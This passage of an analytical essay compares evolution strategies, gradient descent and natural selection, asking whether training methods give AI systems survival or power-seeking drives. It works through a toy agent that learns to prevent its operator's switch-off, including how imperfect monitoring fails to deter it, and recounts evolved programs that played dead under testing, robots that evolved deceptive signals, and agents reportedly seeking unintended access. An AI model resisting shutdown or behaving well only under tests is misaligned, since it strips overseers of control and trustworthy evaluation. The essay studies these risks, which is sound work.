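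Grimmer also objects that β comes from physics, where it represents temperature. Training usually lowers the learning rate over time, which in this model would require the environment to cool or the mutation rate to fall on a schedule. There is no biological reason to expect either.

### Survival of the flattest

Robustness looks like a more specific link between ES and evolution. In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues studied Avida, a software platform in which small self-copying programs compete for computing resources. They found that when mutation rates were high, programs that copied themselves more slowly could displace faster ones if mutations harmed the slower programs less. They called this "survival of the flattest" because the winners occupied a flatter part of the fitness landscape.

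For example, suppose a fast type produces 10 offspring and a slow type produces 6. At a low mutation rate, mutations kill 5% of the fast type's offspring and 1% of the slow type's, which leaves 9.5 and 5.9. At a high mutation rate, they kill 60% and 20%, which leaves 4.0 and 4.8, so the slow type takes over.

ES makes the same kind of comparison when it averages its copies' rewards, which is why the broad peak overtook the higher, narrow one in the earlier example. Both effects depend on mutations large enough to do damage, which is consistent with ES behaving just like noisy SGD at a σ of 0.002.

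In Lehman and colleagues' walking experiment, the genetic algorithm (GA) produced the least robust networks, although it has real descendants and ES does not. Survival of the flattest, which is selection for lineages that tolerate mutation, takes generations to work. The GA's mutations were also smaller, so they did less harm to the offspring of fragile parents.

Another difference appears in the Donut, where large noise led ES into the pit at the summit. A natural population living around the rim would also have its average in the pit, but none of its members would have to be there, whereas in ES the average is the network that people use.

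The parallel also extends beyond ES. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic connect a class of evolutionary algorithms to SGD in the limit. According to Grimmer, they treat the flat regions that SGD is supposed to find as the counterpart of survival of the flattest. Researchers still dispute whether SGD reliably finds such regions.

### Random drift

The random walk of the weights under ES closely resembles genetic drift. If a parameter has no effect on the reward, its covariance with relative fitness is zero on average, but in a sample of N copies the covariance has a variance of about Var(w) · Var(z)/N. With z-scored rewards, Var(w) is (α/σ)² and Var(z) is σ², which gives α²/N. This is the variance per update in the random-walk formula that predicted how far Hoy and colleagues' models would move. It shrinks as N grows, just as drift in nature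 weakens in larger populations.

The causes differ slightly, though. A gene with no effect on fitness can become common because some of its carriers happened to have more offspring. In ES, a parameter with no effect moves because its random changes in the high-reward copies happened to be mostly in one direction. This is more like genetic hitchhiking, where a neutral gene spreads because it shares a genome with a useful one.

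Natural selection and ES behave differently in a maze that Grimmer describes, where fitness is constant in the corridors, zero in the walls and higher beyond the exit. A single line of descent eventually gets out by drift. A large population gets out without drift, because mutation spreads it along the corridors until some members reach the exit. If an ES with mirrored pairs has a cloud of copies that fits inside a corridor, all the copies receive the same reward, so their contributions cancel and the network never moves. The cloud doesn't spread either, because ES redraws it at the same size each time.

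On most real tasks, however, rewards differ between copies, and ES then drifts in a way that SGD does not. If moving in some direction does not change the loss on any training example, every example's gradient is perpendicular to that direction, so plain SGD never moves along it. ES drifts along it as fast as along any other direction. In this respect, ES is closer to a natural population than to SGD, but drift does not produce adaptation.

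### Four processes compared

The comparison also depends on what evolves. In a reply to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), Steven Byrnes argued that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, which then learns during the animal's lifetime. He acknowledged another school of thought, which he associates with Steven Pinker among others, that gives lifetime learning a smaller role. If Byrnes is right, a genome serves a different function from a network's parameters, which usually produce the trained behaviour directly, whether the network was trained with ES or SGD.

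The genetic algorithm in the table comes from Such and colleagues at Uber AI Labs, who published it in 2017. It makes each new network by copying one earlier network and adding noise. The program can therefore store a network as a pedigree, a list of random seeds with one for the original ancestor and one for each mutation since. A perturbed copy in ES has no such pedigree, because its parent was computed from averages over all the earlier copies.

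| | ES | Genetic algorithm (Such and colleagues) | SGD | Natural population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity | All copies share one parent, and their differences survive only in an average | Each offspring inherits the parameters of one parent, plus noise | One network carries its parameters from step to step and has no offspring | Offspring resemble their own parents more than they resemble other members |
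| Survival | The current network always continues, and every copy disappears | The best networks become parents, and the rest disappear | The one network always continues | Survival depends on an individual's traits and on luck |
| Source of fitness | The designer's reward, averaged over the copies | The designer's reward for each network separately | The designer's loss on a sample of data | Number of descendants, in an environment that includes other organisms |
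| Use of failures | Low scores push the network away, and worse scores usually push harder | Failed networks have no offspring, however badly they failed | SGD calculates the slope, so it needs no failed variants | Less successful individuals leave fewer descendants, so their heritable traits become rarer |

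## Whether the training method matters for survival and power-seeking drives

Natural selection favors avoiding death because an animal that lives longer can have more young. A perturbed copy in ES has no descendants, so lasting longer gives it no reproductive advantage. Whether this difference is reassuring depends on where survival and power-seeking drives come from, and according to a popular argument about AI, they come from natural selection.

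### The argument from evolution

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker distinguishes intelligence, the ability to find new means to a goal, from the goal itself. Human intelligence evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, so human reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". Pinker sees no reason why a machine's intelligence should come with the same goals.

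The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made nearly the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that natural selection built the goals of survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems did not go through it, they argued, so they "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Among other evidence, they cited female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate.

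The elephant example supports the claim that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal want to dominate others. But female elephants evolved too, so natural selection doesn't always produce that desire either. It produces a survival instinct far more consistently, since nearly every animal has some way of avoiding harm. The argument from evolution therefore explains the origin of the survival instinct better than it explains the desire to dominate.

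The argument also doesn't rule out survival drives in a machine that never went through natural selection, because such a machine might get them from another source. Zador and LeCun conclude that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world, but their argument supports only the weaker claim that it need not want to.

According to *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about natural selection and AI, optimists think that evolved intelligence from distant galaxies might threaten us but intelligence we create would not. An ES seems to blur this distinction, because people write the algorithm and call it evolution. Anyone who accepts the optimists' argument should therefore want to know whether ES-trained networks count as evolved intelligence.

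### Reasons to survive that don't depend on evolution

The best-known reply is that survival helps with almost any goal. In a 2008 talk published in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If the robot understands that it can't play once it is turned off, it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. For the same reason, it might copy itself to other machines and take resources that help it play.

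Omohundro assumed only that the system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He said he didn't care whether it was built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. If he is right, the choice between ES and SGD matters only if it affects which goals a system has or how well it plans.

He did give evolution a role. Competitors can exploit an animal's irrational habits, so natural selection tends to remove such habits, as markets do among firms. But both processes correct only the weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting at the time. A machine that could examine and rewrite itself might look for all its weaknesses in advance. In his account, a good planner could therefore work out directly the behaviour that natural selection produces slowly.

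In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) accepts much of what Pinker says about motives. An artificial mind need not care about injury, food or offspring for their own sake, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach. But Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" thesis is that agents with very different final goals would still have reasons to pursue some of the same means. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, and matter, energy and time are useful for almost any goal.

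He attaches several conditions. A program that can make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to protect any one of them, as long as some duplicate keeps pursuing the goal. An agent without efficient technology may gain too little from extra resources to justify the effort of acquiring them. Powerful competitors complicate the reasoning further.

Bostrom also thinks "drive" is a misleading word for such tendencies. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An instrumental reason disappears when the circumstances change, so a chess robot might let someone turn it off if it knew that an identical robot would take over its games. To give the robot a stable survival drive, training would have to make it resist being turned off even then.

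Some philosophers doubt the reasons are this general. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study an agent whose desires are picked at random. He found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. He did not find better than even odds that it would choose to promote its own survival or acquire resources. One objection is that his models leave out actions that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, which are the kind at issue. The dispute is partly about whether a randomly chosen goal is a good guide to the goals people will give machines.

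In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry (2026) objects that instrumental convergence treats AI too much like an evolved organism. A properly designed system would have conditional goals under outside control. A robot whose goal is to play good chess whenever its owner wants a game has no obvious reason to resist when the owner wants to stop.

That may be true, but it doesn't contradict Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and a conditional goal is one way to counteract them. People still dispute how easily designers can give a system such a goal. Designers train a large neural network on a reward rather than writing goals directly into it, and the network may learn whatever the reward happens to favour.

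### An agent that earns more by avoiding switch-off

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in a 100-step episode, and an operator will switch it off at step 50 unless it acts to prevent this. The agent scores 100 if it prevents the shutdown and 50 if it doesn't.

ES raises the tendency to avoid switch-off if some perturbed copies avoid it and score higher than those that don't. If the copy that avoids switch-off in a mirrored pair scores 100 and the other scores 50, z-scoring turns the rewards into +1 and −1, and the update moves the network towards the copy that avoided it. That copy only needs to take an action that leads to a higher score, and doesn't need to represent the operator or want to continue.

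A policy gradient method does the same thing by varying the action. Let p be the probability that the agent prevents the switch-off, and let x be a parameter that controls it, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope of log p with respect to x is 1 − p, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p. Weighting each by its reward and its probability gives

100 · p(1 − p) − 50 · (1 − p)p = 50p(1 − p)

The expected score is 50 + 50p, and its slope with respect to x is also 50p(1 − p), so ES with a small σ estimates the same quantity. If the agent prevents the switch-off one time in ten, both methods estimate a slope of 4.5 points per unit of x.

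Now suppose the agent earns 50 points for finishing a task by step 50, and nothing afterwards. It scores 50 whether or not it stays on after that, so neither method favours staying on. Random drift in ES may still change x, but is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Training on other tasks could also affect x if the same parameters matter there.

A penalty can reverse the result in either method. If the designer returns to the original reward and deducts 60 points from every agent that prevents the switch-off, avoidance scores 40, less than the 50 for compliance. If a monitor catches only a fraction q of the cases, avoidance scores 100 − 60q on average, which is still more than 50 unless q is at least 5/6. Under weaker monitoring, an agent trained with either ES or a policy gradient would learn to avoid switch-off despite the penalty.

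Reproduction changes the example much more than the choice of estimator does. Suppose each program leaves one copy of itself for every 50 steps it runs, and all the copies start together in the next round. A program that prevents the operator from switching it off leaves two copies instead of one. If one program in a thousand prevents shutdown at the start, about half will do so after ten rounds, because that program will have 1,024 descendants and the others will still number 999. The designer's scores would not affect this outcome unless they decided which programs could make copies.

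So ES doesn't undermine the argument of Pinker, Zador and LeCun. The source of drives they had in mind requires that lasting longer leads to more descendants, and no network in an ES run has descendants. ES can reward an agent for lasting longer, but so can every other reward-based method.

The simulated humanoid is a real example. In the standard task, it earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. A walker that scores about 6,000 therefore gets most of its reward from staying upright. ES, TRPO and the genetic algorithm all produced walkers that do this, but there is no sign that any of these walkers acquired a more general tendency to protect itself.

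An agent trained to play the Atari game Q\*bert is an example in the other direction. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, describes how a team at the University of Freiburg trained the agent with a simple form of ES. The agent learned to earn points by luring an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. Because of a bug, the game did not count the agent's death as a lost life, so the agent could repeat the trick until the run reached its limit of 100,000 frames.

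This would be an odd thing for the agent to learn if calling a training method evolutionary meant that it produced a preference for survival. The reward determined which kind of death mattered in training, and death within the game carried no penalty because it didn't end the episode.

### Where evolution strategies could make a difference

The switch-off example assumes that the agent sometimes finds the action that keeps it running. ES and policy gradients search for actions differently, which could affect how often such behaviour appears.

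Suppose preventing the switch-off takes ten correct moves in a row, and the agent makes each one with probability 0.1. If it picks its moves independently, it will succeed about once in 10 billion attempts. But in ES, a perturbed copy keeps the same changed parameters for its whole episode. If one change raised the probability of all ten moves to 0.9, that copy would succeed about 35% of the time. ES might therefore find some sustained strategies that random actions would almost never produce. This advantage exists only if a single random change can affect all the right moves together, and in a large network most changes won't.

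Another difference is that many policy gradient methods discount delayed rewards, multiplying them by a number γ, slightly below 1, for each step between the action and the reward. ES adds up all the rewards in an episode without discounting them. Salimans and colleagues listed this among its advantages, and also noted that the noise in its estimate does not grow with the number of actions in an episode.

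In the switch-off example, suppose the agent can secure the 50 extra points only by preparing at the start, which immediately loses it 1 point. Under ES, preparing gives a net gain of 49. With γ = 0.99, the later points are worth about 24 at the start, so a policy gradient method would still favour preparing. With γ = 0.9, they are worth about 0.05, so the policy gradient method would train the agent not to prepare.

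So ES can reinforce early preparation for a distant switch-off in cases where a heavily discounted method would discourage it. This difference affects the kind of long-term behaviour that people worry about, but its source is the discount, not evolution. A policy gradient method with γ = 1 would favour preparation as much as ES does. GRPO, in its usual form for language models, gives every word of an answer the same credit, so the difference mostly disappears.

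Neither method rewards what happens after an episode ends. A perturbed copy that acted to persist beyond its own episode would not score higher for doing so, unless reward from a later episode counted toward its score.

The ES networks in the walking experiment were robust. If an ES-trained network acquired an unwanted drive, that drive might also be robust, and harder to remove through later training.

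This is conjecture, and we should be cautious about it because retraining doesn't change parameters at random. Where the reward has a constant slope, a step along the gradient changes it √d times as much as a typical random step of the same length, where d is the number of parameters. For a walker with 167,000 parameters, that is a factor of about 409. A network that withstands random changes of length 8.2 might therefore be vulnerable to a change of length 0.02 along the gradient. The experiment also measured how much reward the walkers kept on their own task, not how hard it would be to train a particular habit out of them.

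The little evidence from language models doesn't support the conjecture either. When Hoy and colleagues trained models on one task after another, the ES models lost more of their skill at the first task than the GRPO models did. But each model continued with the method it had started with, so noise in the later ES updates may have caused the extra loss. A direct test would train an unwanted habit into one model with ES and another with GRPO until both showed it equally often, then retrain both the same way and count the steps each needed to lose it.

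Nobody seems to have published a test of whether ES-trained models seek power or resist shutdown more than other models. The comparisons with GRPO did not measure either behavior, and in the small experiment on reward hacking, the model had nothing to gain by avoiding shutdown.

Such a test would also have to account for pretraining. A language model's pretraining text includes a great deal by people who fear death and want money, and the model may reproduce some of that behaviour whichever method tunes it later. The fairest comparison would start from one pretrained model, tune it with each method until the task scores matched, and include the original model as a control. It should also vary whether staying on earns any reward, since this is expected to matter more than the method, based on the switch-off example.

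METR's August 2026 report on the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face describes OpenAI agents that were reportedly trained with reinforcement learning, so agents evidently don't need evolutionary training to pursue access that nobody meant them to have.

### Programs that do reproduce

Natural selection can operate inside a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* distinguishes two ways to set it up. In one, which resembles horse breeding, the researcher writes a fitness function and the program breeds whatever scores well. In the other, the researcher sets no target. Self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory, and those that don't last long enough to reproduce disappear.

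Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a famous example of open competition. He wrote one program of 80 instructions that could copy itself into free memory. Random errors changed the instructions. When the memory filled up, the system removed programs, generally starting with the oldest and those that made the most mistakes. Ray chose these rules but never scored the programs for doing anything useful.

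Shorter programs soon appeared because they could copy themselves faster. Some were parasites of only 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts evolved resistance to these parasites, and later programs exploited the parasites by taking their processor time.

Tierra supports the view that real reproduction leads to competition for resources without anyone specifying it. It is weaker evidence for a survival instinct. Efficient copying spread in Tierra, and a program could succeed by copying itself quickly even if it did nothing to prolong its own existence. Natural selection favours survival only to the extent that survival leads to more descendants. Some salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn.

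Avida, the platform on which Wilke and colleagues found survival of the flattest, is a mixed case. Researchers can give extra processor time to programs that perform chosen tasks, which lets those programs copy themselves faster, but a program's success still depends on how many copies it leaves.

Charles Ofria, who helped create Avida, learned how much this matters when he tried to stop his programs from getting better at replicating. He wanted to study how they tolerated mutations without faster copying affecting the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and tested the mutant's replication speed in an isolated environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.

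This worked for a while, but then replication rates began to rise again. Ofria discovered that he had always used the same inputs in the test environment. The programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so they seemed dead during the test and copied themselves quickly afterwards.

He then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This only partly solved the problem, because some programs began performing the tasks that sped up their replication just some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any program that outpaced its ancestors.

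Nobody had given these programs a goal of deceiving the test, and they were far too simple to plan. Only the mutants that happened to behave differently under test conditions survived. This is a disturbing example for anyone who relies on tests to keep dangerous systems out of use.

Something similar could happen in ES, but not in the same form. Ofria's programs gained from replicating quickly outside the test, where he was not measuring their replication. A perturbed copy does not exist outside its episode, so it gains only from the reward that the algorithm records. ES could still train a network to behave well under a monitor and badly elsewhere, if bad behaviour raised the recorded reward and was penalised only under the monitor. A policy gradient method could do the same.

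*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes a more recent system, in which a neural network controls each agent's movements on a large grid where food grows. Agents reproduce when they have enough energy and die when they run out. Offspring inherit their parent's network with random changes. "Non-episodic" means that neither the world nor the population ever restarts.

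The random changes to the parameters resemble the noise in ES, but here the offspring keep them and pass them to their descendants. The researchers designed the agents' physiology and how food grows, and gave no reward for foraging well. Agents still evolved foraging strategies, including some that were sustainable for the whole group. A population that eats all its food at once leaves nothing to regrow, so real reproduction need not lead to unlimited consumption. The outcome also depends on the environment where the agents reproduce.

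Deception can evolve under a designer's fitness function too. In another experiment from the 2018 collection, Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots to find food and avoid poison. The robots could signal with a blue light. When some of them began to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up at the poison. In other runs, robots that had found food hid their lights by driving behind the food. The researchers set the fitness function, but the robots were competing with one another, so misleading a rival could increase a robot's fitness. Training agents to compete for reward could produce deception in the same way, whether the method is ES or reinforcement learning.

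### Selection among deployed systems

Even if no training method involves natural selection, AI systems might undergo it after training. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that companies, governments and users will select among AI systems by deciding which to keep, copy and imitate. This selection could happen to systems trained with SGD, ES or any other method.

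Hendrycks uses a slightly reworded version of Lewontin's conditions. Systems will vary because different users want different things. New versions will resemble old ones because developers customise existing systems, copy competitors' ideas and reuse data. Some designs will spread more than others. He stresses that one system does not have to produce another, since the Price equation requires only some similarity between successive versions. Web browsers have changed in this way, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

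One of Hendrycks's examples is close to the switch-off case. A company uses two AI systems, one that is easy to deactivate and one so embedded in daily operations that deactivating it would be a nuisance. The company is more likely to deactivate the first, leaving the second to influence what comes next. Hendrycks expects similar pressure to favour systems that gain resources, appear more useful than they are, or break rules when nobody is likely to notice. He calls this behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

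As an invented example of how fast this could work, suppose both systems start with 100 customers, and the easy system loses 20% of its remaining customers each year while the other loses 5%. If neither gains new customers, the easy system has about 11 left after ten years and the other has about 60.

But customers also choose what to buy. If they prefer a system that they can turn off, the one that is easy to turn off might gain new customers equal to 30% of its total each year, and the other only 5%. The first would then grow by 10% a year, reaching about 259 customers after ten years, while the other stayed at 100. Which system spreads more therefore depends on what customers want and how well they can judge whether a system offers it.

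An essay on the website Human Progress makes this its main objection. It compares AI development to domestication, in which people choose the animals that suit them, and argues that human control will make AI systems cooperative and safe. Strong selection can also produce docility, as it did in dogs and Belyaev's tame foxes.

Hendrycks can reply that breeders can see whether a fox bites, but customers may not see how an AI system gets its results. A system that only appears useful can therefore sell as well as one that is useful. Competition could also push firms to accept risks that none of them would choose alone. If a rival's system earns more by bending the law, a careful firm may have to copy it or lose business. I find this argument more convincing about companies than about drives in AI systems, since the companies would be making the selfish choice.

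A further difficulty is heredity, because selection can accumulate only traits that pass to later versions, such as a tendency to discourage users from leaving. Like old payroll software, a system may be hard to deactivate because of how one customer connected it, but the next model does not automatically inherit those connections.

Developers can also remove a trait deliberately. This falls under the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes between one version and the next. Suppose customers' choices raise the share of systems with some unwanted trait by 5 percentage points per generation, while retraining lowers it by 10. The trait becomes rarer even though the market favours it, so Lewontin's conditions can all hold while designers have more influence than selection does.

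People would have less influence if generations became very short. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that design their successors and change their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, too fast for people to inspect each version. Changes could then accumulate over many more generations. This scenario depends on people handing over both the design of new systems and the decision about which ones to run.

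The two sides are closer on that point than they seem. Hendrycks accepts that coordination between countries and companies could prevent the competition his argument depends on, and Human Progress warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments. An AI system that earned money and rented computers to run more copies of itself would be in much the same position as Ray's programs in Tierra, even if its developers had trained it entirely with SGD.
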